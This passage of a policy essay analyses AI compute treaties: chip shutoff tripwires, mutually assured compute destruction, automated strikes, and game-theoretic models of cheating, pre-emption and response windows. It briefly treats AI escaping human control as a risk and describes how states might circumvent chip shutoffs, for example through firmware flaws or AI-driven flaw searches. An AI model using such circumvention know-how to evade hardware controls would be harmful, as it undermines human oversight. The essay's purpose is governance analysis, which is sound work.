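| Cost of losing A's own compute | If firing removes all the danger | If firing removes half the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | A never gains by firing |

Early in the treaty, when A's economy needs little AI, a modest fear of catastrophe is enough for A to carry out the threat. Later, when its economy needs more, A may have to be almost sure of catastrophe. The threat therefore weakens as the compute it is meant to restrain accumulates.

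The threat can still deter B if B is unsure that A will fire. Suppose B gains G if A lets the breakout go ahead and loses L if A fires. B should hold back if it thinks the chance of A firing is above G/(G + L). If B would lose four times what it stands to gain, any chance above 20% is enough. The spread of AI through the economy strengthens deterrence by raising B's losses along with A's. But if B believes that a breakout would give it lasting superiority over every rival, its gain might be nine times its loss, and the chance of A firing would then have to be above 90%. MACD would therefore be less likely to deter a breakout the more B expected to gain relative to what it could lose.

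Kokotajlo's main answer to the credibility objection is that A would be afraid enough to carry out the threat. A government that expected B's AI to escape human control would give up its own data centres to prevent that. It might do the same if it thought the AI would stay under control but expected B to use it to conquer the world. This second motive strengthens the threat, because A's leaders could have it without believing that AI might turn on its makers. However, copied models weaken this motive most, since B might keep its lead after losing its chips. B would still need chips to run a stolen or hidden model, so it would start ahead, but AI development would be much slower.

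Forethought replies that the treaty would need this conviction to last through changes of president and shifts in public opinion. Kokotajlo himself described to 80,000 Hours how it could fail. In his scenario, several years into the deal, a new American president favours faster AI, and safety research has made real progress. Some American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely, and they start letting AI systems improve themselves. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine. They may also be "too chicken" to blow up the data centres, so the United States goes ahead despite their threat.

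In the table's terms, a 10% chance of disaster isn't enough to make A fire once its own compute is worth 20. Yet no government would knowingly accept that risk from, say, a nuclear power station. Kokotajlo thinks the world would still be better off than it is today, because it would have had several years to study the technology and criticise the companies' safety arguments. That is a good argument for openness and delay, but MACD doesn't stop anything in his story.

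Forethought would prefer to put less compute at risk. It leans towards a treaty that bans new data centres and chip factories but lets AI improve slowly through better software. If that treaty broke down, the two sides would still need time to build more chips, and there would be no vast new stock to destroy. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with that version. He prefers his own mainly because governments can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm, and because extra compute would let companies use safer but less efficient methods.

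### Can silence do what an order can't?

A hesitant government would surely find it easier to withhold a continue message than to bomb a data centre, which requires a leader to give an order that may kill people and start a war. A can withhold the message by doing nothing. Nobody has to die, and A can restart the chips with a new signature.

In practice, though, a computer would sign and send A's messages to millions of chips, and someone would have to order it to stop. Inaction would stop the chips only if the treaty required a person or a body to approve each renewal. If A's cabinet then spent a week arguing about whether B was cheating, the permission would lapse in the meantime. This would help with one of Forethought's worries, that a government might deliberate for days while the breakout ran its course. But an unrelated political fight in A could also stop B's chips. The US Congress,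 for example, has several times shut down much of the federal government by missing its own budget deadlines.

Stopping its messages instead doesn't change what A would lose either. B can stop sending messages just as easily, and A's leaders know it, so they would still be choosing to cut off their own hospitals and businesses.

A partial shutoff would do more to reduce what A would lose by carrying out the threat. Operating licences are specific to individual chips, so A could let them lapse only at the group of data centres with the odd electricity readings. If those centres held 5% of B's compute, B might respond by stopping 5% of A's. Both sides could restore the chips once B had explained the readings. A's leaders could plausibly carry out this threat at the first serious sign of trouble, even if they weren't convinced that catastrophe was near.

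A shutoff with consequences mild enough to make the threat believable in a real breakout would also be tempting to use in a trade dispute, such as one over tariffs, which is why Kokotajlo wants the chips destroyed instead. Stopping chips without destroying them is also dangerous because B would still have the hardware, and its engineers could spend the crisis trying to disable the shutoff. Thorough destruction would avoid this but make any mistake permanent.

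### Taking the decision out of human hands

Leaders might lose their nerve and not carry out the threat. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. B could then no longer hope that A's leaders would back down.

Strategists considered the same idea for nuclear weapons. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a device buried deep underground that would kill everyone on Earth if its sensors registered, for instance, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn wrote that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He thought the machine did very well on most of these, but he rejected it because it wasn't controllable enough. If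 deterrence failed even once, the machine would kill too many people, too automatically.

An automated version of MACD would be less frightening than Kahn's machine, but the threat of losing most of a modern economy would still be frightening enough. It would be cheap to install compared with the value of what it protects, and inexorable unless B had secretly disabled it. To make it persuasive, A would have to let B's experts examine how it worked, which would also help them look for ways around it. Its safety from accidents would depend on whether its sensors could distinguish a breakout from a repair job.

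Control is also a problem for Forethought's proposal, which automates the strike so that A's leaders can't hesitate. If they keep a way to call it off, B can hope they will use it, but without that option, they couldn't stop a strike triggered by a false alarm. Kahn's reason for rejecting his machine is weaker here, since an accidental strike would leave most people alive. It would be weaker still if the system only stopped the chips and someone could restart them. But Forethought's version uses bombs, and a government that saw them falling might respond before it learned that a treaty mechanism had sent them.

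Automatic bombing would also break the Shenzhen agreement on human involvement in major military operations, if Bessent described the agreement correctly. And it would let AI systems launch attacks to enforce a treaty meant mainly to keep AI under human control. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, the closest anyone has come to building Kahn's machine, reportedly left the final launch to officers in a bunker.

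Kahn also described a variant that more closely resembles a treaty tripwire, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". Its computer would monitor world affairs and set the machine off if the Soviet Union did anything on a published list of forbidden acts. Counting nuclear explosions is fairly simple, but enforcing such a list requires interpreting what people are doing, and the facts would be much more ambiguous under an AI treaty than in Kahn's examples.

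### Leaving something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a way to make a threat believable without making it automatic, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that would never deliberately start a disaster can take steps that make one more likely, and keep taking them until the other side gives in. Two people roped together at the edge of a cliff can threaten each other this way by dancing near the edge, even if neither would jump.

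A could do something similar with continue messages. It could make each message last a day instead of a month and require several quarrelling officials to approve each one, rather than announce that it will stop B's chips. If there is a 2% chance each day that the approval fails and B's chips stop, the chance of a stoppage within 30 days is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. A accepts only a small risk on the first day, which is far easier to believe than a promise to wreck its own economy. B can end the danger at any time by opening its data centres to inspection.

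The method needs time because the pressure comes from risk that builds up daily. If B could finish its breakout in a week, there would be only about a 13% chance that the chips had stopped by then. A would have to raise the daily risk sharply, and at some point that is no easier than triggering the shutoff deliberately. B could also use the same method against A by making the messages to A's chips unreliable. If both do this, the chips may stop when neither government wants them to.

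### The chipmaking machines in Taiwan

The closest thing to a compute denial tripwire now in place appears to be in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that TSMC and the Dutch company ASML could disable TSMC's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded. Only ASML makes these machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. According to Bloomberg, ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut them down remotely. The companies declined to comment, and nobody has tested the shutoff in a war.

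The report suggests that a supplier can keep the power to disable very valuable equipment in another country, and that the owner will tolerate this. The machines already depend on ASML for regular servicing and updates. But the arrangement isn't mutual, and the decision to disable the equipment would be easier than under MACD. Once Chinese troops reached the factories, Taiwan would have lost them anyway, so it would lose little more by disabling the machines. Under MACD, A would have to give up working data centres that it still had.

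Some strategists want to go further and threaten to destroy the factories. In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued that Taiwan and the United States could deter an invasion by making it certain that China would not capture TSMC intact. They recognized that Taiwan's leaders might not carry out the threat, and Forethought sees the same weakness in MACD. They suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed.

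The reaction in Taiwan supports the view that owners resist such threats. In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a US congressman, mentioned the idea of telling China that America would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan, though he said he wasn't endorsing it. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy about $2 trillion in the first year. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying Taiwan's facilities.

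Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, argued in October 2022 that no one would need to blow up TSMC's factories, because the company couldn't keep producing without foreign equipment and parts such as ASML's. A threat to cut off those supplies is easy to believe, since suppliers would be unlikely to keep serving a customer they were at war with. But it would take effect slowly, because machines may run for weeks or months after they miss their servicing. That delay would matter little to an army that meant to hold Taiwan permanently, but it could give a country enough time to break out of an AI treaty.

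## When would it pay to act before the tripwire fires?

A government considering whether to break a compute treaty in a quiet year has to weigh what it could gain and whether it would get away with it. In a crisis, it also has to consider what its rival is about to do, and it may act first if it expects the rival to break the treaty, even if it would rather keep the treaty itself. The evidence on both decisions comes from formal models, which can show how much each assumption matters but can't predict what leaders would do.

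### Cheating in calm times

Aarne and Petrie model the quiet years as a game between two powers, each of which can keep the treaty or secretly break it. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, it drops the limits too, and they race.

Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race safely is worth U(W). Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or AI that nobody can control. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in such a catastrophe. P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it defects from the treaty first.

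A state that cheats first gets U(W) only if the race avoids catastrophe and the state then wins. The treaty therefore holds as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie try U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1. With these values, cheating is worthwhile only for a state that puts its chance of winning above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. They expect a cheating state's chance to be close to 50% if its rival finds out quickly, which is well below that threshold.

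The margin depends heavily on setting U(W) at 1.5. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a government that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put U(W) anywhere from 2 to 10. One that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. Their figure for P(doom) starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because that answer allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate, and an open race should be more dangerous.

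| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of catastrophe, P(doom) | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 22% |

In the last row, a government would cheat even if it expected to lose the race three times out of four.

Aarne and Petrie also mistakenly claim that if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), keeping the treaty is best however sure a state is of winning. If a state is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1 and the condition for keeping the treaty becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) has to be above 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, a 33% chance of catastrophe is enough to keep everyone in the treaty, while their formula gives 67%. When U(W) is 4, the chance has to be above 75%. Their formula's 25% is dangerously low, because a state sure of winning a race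 with a 30% chance of catastrophe would expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from cheating, against 1 from the treaty. This error doesn't affect the 74%.

The assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe is harder to defend. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that this makes cheating more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 68%.

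### When each side is watching the other

In that model, B acts only if A cheats, so A never has to worry about what B will do next. A crisis is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter stays if he trusts the other to stay, and otherwise goes after the hare.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that in a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is each player's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, defecting is best only for a player who expects the other to defect. Reassurance can therefore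 keep both sides cooperating, but a rumour that one side is about to defect can lead the other to defect too.

Suppose A must decide tonight, and "acting" covers anything it might do to get its blow in first. If both sides wait, A gets 1. If A acts and B would have waited, A gets a. If both act, A gets r. If A waits and B acts, A gets w. Let q be the chance, in the eyes of A's leaders, that B will act. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) + qw, and acting is worth (1 − q)a + qr. Acting is better when

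q > (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (r − w)]

The term 1 − a is what A loses by acting when B would have waited, and r − w is what A gains by acting when B was going to act anyway. The payoffs in this table are invented and only illustrate how the threshold moves.

| Situation | a | r | w | A should act if it thinks the chance that B will act is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
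| Reserve compute softens the blow of a cut-off | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 86% |
| Acting first is almost as good as peace | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Reserve compute helps A whoever acts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 40% |

If w rises as high as r, A gains nothing by acting early and should always wait. If a rises above 1, A should act whatever it expects B to do, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A threshold below 50% is also dangerous, because if A's leaders have no idea what B will do and so assume even odds, they should act.

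With the numbers in the last row, reserve compute lowers A's threshold for striking first from 60% to 40%, because the spare chips would also help A withstand B's retaliation. Reserves would calm a crisis only if they helped a state that waited much more than one that attacked.

On the night of the odd electricity readings, A's analysts put the chance that B is breaking out at one in ten. There is a 90% chance that B is innocent, but an innocent B might still act out of fear of A. If the chance that an innocent B does so is f, then q is 0.1 + 0.9f. With a threshold of 60%, A should act only if f is above 56%. With a threshold of 33%, f only has to be above 26%, so A's leaders could have reason to act without believing that B is cheating, if they think there is about a one in four chance that an honest B is frightened enough to act.

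The starting suspicion may also grow with time. Forethought expects that under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, more and more companies and countries would gather enough chips and software for a fast breakout during the 2030s. If each project has a 5% chance of attempting a breakout in a tense month, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five independent projects will.

### Four ways to act first

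A's obvious first move is to cut off B's chips, but this alone gains A very little because B can then cut off A's. In the table's terms, w is almost as high as r. If r is 0.4 and w is 0.39, A should wait unless it is 97% sure that B will act. Working shutoffs on both sides therefore do little to encourage either side to use its shutoff first.

A could instead free its own chips from the shutoff. The tripwire itself creates this temptation, since a state with unrestricted chips has nothing to free. A could do this quietly, starting years before any crisis. But a workaround may not last. If it relies on a flaw in the chips' firmware, the next update could remove the flaw, perhaps by accident. A state that can exploit such a flaw and sees a crisis coming has a reason to use it before the update arrives.

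The third option is to use force, either by seizing the rival's data centres or by sending troops to hold your own. Chips that stop working without a signature don't make force much more attractive, because nobody has to reach the building to disable them. MACD does, because it deliberately puts each side's data centres where the other can reach them. Friedman objects that such sites would be valuable economic hostages under "use-it-or-lose-it pressures", which would encourage pre-emption, seizure and sabotage. Nuclear forces built to survive an attack create less of that pressure.

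In Forethought's sketch, a determined defector would first corrupt the monitoring, then start a secret intelligence explosion and copy the new models and discoveries to safety as they appeared. Meanwhile, it would prepare to defend its data centres for as long as possible and to destroy the rival's as soon as the rival found out. It might also disrupt the rival's forces and fly in its own troops. Forethought suggests barring each country from having any military presence near its own data centres or anywhere near the country that hosts them. A state that moved troops in during a crisis would then at least be breaking a clear rule, though an anxious government might do so only to protect its property.

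Finally, a state could sprint, putting every chip it has on a forbidden training run and hoping to finish before anyone stops it. The effect of a shutoff depends on its speed. A sprint is hopeless if licences last an hour. But if they last three months and A stops signing, B's chips will keep working for an average of 45 days, with no prospect of renewal. B's leaders would be strongly tempted to spend those days on whatever might save them, and even a rumour that A was about to stop signing could tempt them in the same way. Plan A would also help the sprinter, because it requires companies to publish new algorithms, including those the treaty's governing body considers too dangerous to use. A defector could start using all of them at once.

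### When only one side is free

A treaty could rely on verification alone, which would let each side see what the other's chips are doing but not stop them. Or it could bind the chips, so that they block forbidden work or shut down without a licence. Binding is safer as long as it works, because B can't break out at all, but Aarne and Petrie explain how it could turn out to be less stable than verification alone.

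Suppose B breaks a treaty that relies on verification. When A finds out, it can use its own chips to respond the same day, so B's head start is small and its chance of winning stays fairly close to 50%. Now suppose the chips are bound and B has found a way to unbind its own. A's chips are still bound by the treaty, and if the two blocs have a mutual veto, A also needs B's signature to run them. B can keep working while A cannot. If that gives B a 90% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.2, and the treaty no longer holds.

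B would have to trust its workaround, though. Suppose B has a 90% chance of winning if the workaround holds and a 10% chance if A discovers it and cuts B off in time. B's overall chance passes the 74% limit only if B is more than 80% sure that the workaround will hold. That is a lot of confidence in something B can't test on many chips without risking discovery. A treaty with binding rules might therefore survive a good deal of secret work on workarounds and fail only when one side's engineers became very confident that theirs would hold.

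How they free the chips matters too. If they have to open up chips one at a time, freeing a useful number is slow, and A has time to notice. A software flaw could free a huge number very quickly, and Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might put states off signing. Forethought worries that a defector could use millions of AI systems as capable as human experts to search for such flaws. It proposes guardrails on AI systems worldwide to block such searches, but admits that the people who protect the mechanism also need to study its weaknesses.

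None of this makes verification alone safe. Both sides would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, and if the treaty collapsed they could immediately use them all for forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie warn of an "extremely rapid and dangerous race". That danger might help hold the treaty together. If a race raised P(doom) from 10% to 25%, cheating would be worthwhile only with a better than 89% chance of winning. But a government that relied on this effect would be assuming that its rival feared a race as much as it did, which is a weak basis for a treaty. Still, both sides would at least be free to race from the start, whereas a binding treaty can fail on one side while the other still believes it holds.

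### Unequal losses

The models so far treat A and B as equals. The United States and China would be unequal under Plan A, because what each could keep after a shutoff would depend on what it had before the deal. Forethought uses the plan's projections for 2040. "Cold storage" is reserve compute that MACD doesn't threaten, and each country would hold it in proportion to the compute it had before the deal.

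| | Share of all compute in 2040 | Share of reserve compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

While the deal lasts, the United States has 1.75 times as much compute as China. After both sides carry out MACD, the United States has ten times as much. If China responded to an American breakout with MACD, it would therefore give the United States a much bigger relative lead in compute.

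A Chinese government that expected a collapse would do badly by cutting off American chips first, because the United States would retaliate and leave it with a tenth of America's compute. It would do better to keep its own chips running, by circumventing the shutoff or defending the buildings that house them. So the unequal reserves encourage China to circumvent the shutoff and move troops, the preparations most likely to alarm the United States.

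An American government has the opposite temptation. If it cared above all about its lead over China, it might see MACD as a way to widen a narrow lead. But it would lose almost all of its compute. Forethought's figures imply that the world's compute would grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. If the pre-deal stock was 100 units, the United States would have 350,000 units in 2040, and MACD would leave it with 80. A government would choose that deliberately only if it cared far more about its rank than about how much compute it had. In a crisis, though, American leaders might come to think that they were about to lose the 350,000 units anyway, and then their main remaining concern would be the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

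The lead might not last, either. Forethought points out that China would still have the published algorithms and, most likely, up-to-date chip technology, since MACD would destroy neither. Forethought thinks China could well win the race to rebuild because of its industrial advantage over the United States.

The size of the imbalance would depend on when the treaty began and how negotiators measured computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75% of the computing performance in its worldwide dataset and China 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at around 11%, measured by electrical power, and assumes that it will reach about 15% by 2031. If a treaty let each country keep the computing power it had at signing, China would have a reason to build more before it signed.

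A country that is far ahead also has less reason to be in the treaty. With Aarne and Petrie's values, a front-runner with an 80% chance of winning would expect a payoff of 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the treaty. They suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to make the treaty worth more to the leader. It could, for example, accept less than an equal share of the reserves, which would get the leader to sign but create the imbalance just described.

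### Does a shared catastrophe hold anyone back?

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher chance of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive. But Tan (2026) finds in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to go first, because both sides would suffer it whichever of them went first.

Two rivals are each able to deploy a very powerful AI. It is safe with probability π, and if it is safe it is worth V. If it isn't, everyone suffers a loss of D. Deploying costs I. In the simplest version the winner takes everything, so the payoffs are:

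- Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state only has to check whether πV is greater than I.

Let π be 80%, V be 100, D be 500 and I be 10. Going first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and coming second is worth −100. The state expects a loss from deploying but does it anyway because coming second is worse. If D doubles to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −130 and −200, but the gap between them is still 70. Tan calls the range in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". With D at 500, it covers every V between 12.5 and 137.5. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

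Nuclear deterrence avoids this because a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Catastrophe then lowers only the payoff for attacking, so a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting. In Tan's race, waiting protects nobody because the rival deploys instead.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), presents a model that can produce either result. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. Suppose the first to succeed gets 100 and the other gets 20, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates.

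| | B is careful | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 60 | 44 − c |
| A accelerates | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If B is careful, A gets 60 by being careful too and 76 − c by accelerating, where c is the shared danger. Accelerating is better for A when c is 10 but worse when c is 30, so a large enough shared danger deters A. If B accelerates, A gains 16 by accelerating too, whatever c is, because A bears c either way. This second case, in the right-hand column, is Tan's race.

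The two papers therefore differ on whether the rival would hold back if you did, and so on whether your restraint can prevent the catastrophe. Tan draws a similar contrast between the RAND model, in which countries can still choose whether to race, and Tan's own, in which the opponent accelerates by default.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium under another assumption, that the danger depends on how careful the winner is. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe for a better chance of winning, while a state that pauses might still win and would then do so safely. Pausing can therefore reduce the danger even while the rival races. This makes more sense if pausing means running a slow, careful programme rather than halting completely, since a state that had stopped could hardly win.

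They compare the harm of a catastrophe with the benefit of a safe win and sort the results into four "worlds". For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas predict that both will race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause (Trust). Above 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses, and the laggard takes the opportunity to sprint.

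Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, so leaders who aren't sure that superintelligence is within reach are easier to restrain. Roussel and colleagues also find that the urge to pre-empt is strongest when the two sides are close to level. Plan A would bring China closer to level with the United States while it lasted. If MACD then put China far behind, the rivalry could shift from Preemption towards Subversion, with China as the state that sprints. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), another RAND author, also finds that existential risk could create the conditions for cooperation, in this case when the risk accumulates over time.

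The hopeful side of this argument applies when a compute treaty is working well. Each government can see the other holding back, so it gains something by holding back too. A working shutoff also makes one of Tan's assumptions false, because the state that waits can still stop the leader's chips before the leader finishes. But in a crisis, A may come to believe that B will act no matter what, and then the model with the bleak result applies.

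The threat of losing compute can cancel out in the same way. MACD deters A because A would lose its data centres if it broke the deal. Once A's leaders are convinced that B will cut them off anyway, they expect to lose the data centres whether or not they comply, so the threat no longer deters them. Their decision then depends only on what they can save by moving first, and adding more hostage compute would not restrain them.

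Tan and the RAND researchers also agree, for different reasons, that restraint gets harder near the end. In Tan's account, reliable monitoring helps in the early years because a leader who can see that the rival is far from success can afford to be careful. Later, the same monitoring shows the laggard that the leader is almost there, and the laggard may deploy something unsafe in desperation. In a repeated version of the RAND game, careful development also has to be worth more along the way than accelerating. With the figures above and c at 10, it has to be worth at least 0.7 more per round if the chance of success in each round is 10%, and at least 6 more if the chance is 50%. So if a treaty held for ten years, that would not prove it could hold for an eleventh.

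Tan proposes making it less terrible to come second by promising the loser a share of the winnings. In the example with D at 500, the share would have to be about 48% to bring each side's private decision into line with what is best for both together. Either government is unlikely to believe such a promise from the other in the middle of a crisis. Mutual suspicion about safety would strengthen the incentive to go first, because each side could sincerely believe it was saving the world from the other's carelessness. If A thinks that its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and B's only 60%, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170, and a worse catastrophe now does affect the decision, by giving A more reason to hurry.

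### Making it safe to wait

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND, Mazarr worries about the same spiral under MAIM, the theory of deterrence by sabotage. In March 2025, Mazarr and two colleagues had warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence would be good enough to justify an attack, or that anyone could say at what point to launch one.

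A tripwire would deal with the first of these doubts, because a government can refuse to sign licences for a thousand sites as easily as for one. It would not address the other two, and it might even make the poor intelligence more dangerous by making an attack easier to carry out.

Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence by replacing assured retaliation with a standing threat to strike first. A mutual chip shutoff falls between the two, because each side can still retaliate but also threatens to act before the other has done any harm.

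Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and back the promise by making their AI infrastructure more resilient, including by hiding, dispersing and hardening it. Hiding data centres might calm a rivalry where there is no treaty, but it would make a treaty that depends on counting chips unworkable. Mazarr's plan can do without the counting partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through "a thousand incremental steps", so that no single moment would offer total dominance. If he is right, a head start is never worth much and leaders lose little by waiting. Governments willing to sign a compute treaty have presumably concluded that he might be wrong.

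Other kinds of resilience are compatible with a treaty, but not all of them help. Suppose A prepares its hospitals and power grid to run without AI. A then suffers less harm if B cuts it off, but it also suffers less from B's retaliation if it strikes first, and by the same amount. Adding 0.1 to a, r and w in the first row of the crisis table lowers the threshold from 60% to 50%, so A becomes slightly more willing to act.

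Defences against a rival that still has its AI matter most when A has lost its chips and B hasn't, which is the case that makes waiting frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as well as making America's own AI systems more resilient. Missile submarines that B's AI couldn't find, or military networks that it couldn't break into, would raise w much more than a or r. Being wrong about B for a while would then be less dangerous for A, even with its own chips switched off.

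## How much time would there be to respond?

On the night of the odd electricity readings, A's leaders need to know how long they can keep asking questions before it is too late to act. Estimates of this response window range from most of a year to less than a day. All of them come from models, and they differ largely because the models assume different amounts of compute when the treaty fails.

### The clock that runs during a pause

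*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a treaty much like the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Two countries, A and B, stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research and keep building data centres. Country A is six months ahead when the pause begins. Country B cheats by secretly continuing to improve its AI, and Country A stays paused because it hasn't noticed.

You might expect B to catch up in six months, but with Gan's figures it takes 12. B's own research closes a fairly steady amount of the gap each month, while copying A's methods closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. If G is the gap, a is B's own research and δ is the share that copying closes each month, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG and disappears after

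T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the gap is 100 points, B's own research closes 3.4 points a month, and copying closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. B gains about 16.6 points in the first month, and at that pace it would catch up in six months. But copying adds less as the gap shrinks. When 20 points remain, copying adds just 2.6 points a month, so B gains only about 6, mostly from its own research. Because of this slowdown, B takes 12 months to catch up.

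Gan's full version adds compute growth, with each side's compute doubling every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A country that breaks out later in the pause therefore has the same gap to close but more chips to close it with. B needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.61 months if it starts after a year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two. Inspectors comparing the two countries' AI would see no change during that time.

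If compute stopped growing, the time to respond would stop shrinking. This is a point in favour of the treaty Forethought prefers, which bans new data centres and chip factories.

### Why a 32% chance of getting caught is enough

Gan then asks when both countries would willingly stay in such a treaty. Keeping the treaty is worth 2.5 to each country, breaking out unanswered is worth 3.2, an open race is worth 1, and sitting still while the other country advances is worth 0.6. If A discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own development and both countries end up in the race.

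B therefore gains 0.7 by cheating if A doesn't catch it in time, and loses 1.5 if A does. If x is the chance that A catches it in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2x to B. That is less than the 2.5 B gets by not cheating whenever x is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

At that threshold, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. This kind of deterrence affects only whether B decides to cheat. If B's leaders cheat anyway, because they value winning more than A supposes or are reckless, A has about a one in three chance of finding out in time to respond.

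Gan converts this percentage into a number of months by working out how much monitoring each country would accept. Monitoring produces discoveries at random, at an average of m per month, so the chance of none during a window of w months is e^(−mw). A 32% chance of at least one requires mw to be 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains by keeping the treaty instead of racing. This limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. The shortest window in which that much monitoring can deter B is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

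| Month of the pause | B's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries per month needed to deter B | Value of the treaty after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

B's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the countries could still deter each other, but both would rather race, because the monitoring would reduce the payoff from deterrence to less than 1, the payoff from racing.

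How long the treaty stays worthwhile depends heavily on the price of monitoring. Halving the price keeps the treaty worthwhile until month 31.8, and doubling it means the treaty never starts. Even at the original price and on the first day, a country that spent its entire gain from the treaty on monitoring would have only a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time.

The date also depends on how similar the two countries are. If B has as much compute as A and relies entirely on its own research, it makes up a six-month lag in 4.4 months, and no treaty is possible at the original price. Plan A would move the United States and China towards this harder case by bringing their levels of compute closer together.

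These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Every discovery in the model is also true, so A never restarts because of a false alarm. In the model, B wins once it passes A's frozen AI. This may be too pessimistic, because in Gan's figures a leader that waited the full 36 months would fall behind but still be first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, at month 39.6.

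A's threat to restart may not be believable either. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. In the underlying scenario the chance is about 80%, so A would at first rather do nothing than restart. A race would become survivable enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the treaty would then hold only until month 10.4. MACD has a similar weakness.

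### What a chip shutoff would change

In Gan's model, A responds to a breakout by racing. Under a mutual veto, A might be unable to race because its chips need B's signature to run. A would then have to stop B instead, and the effect on deterrence would depend on how much worse off that left B.

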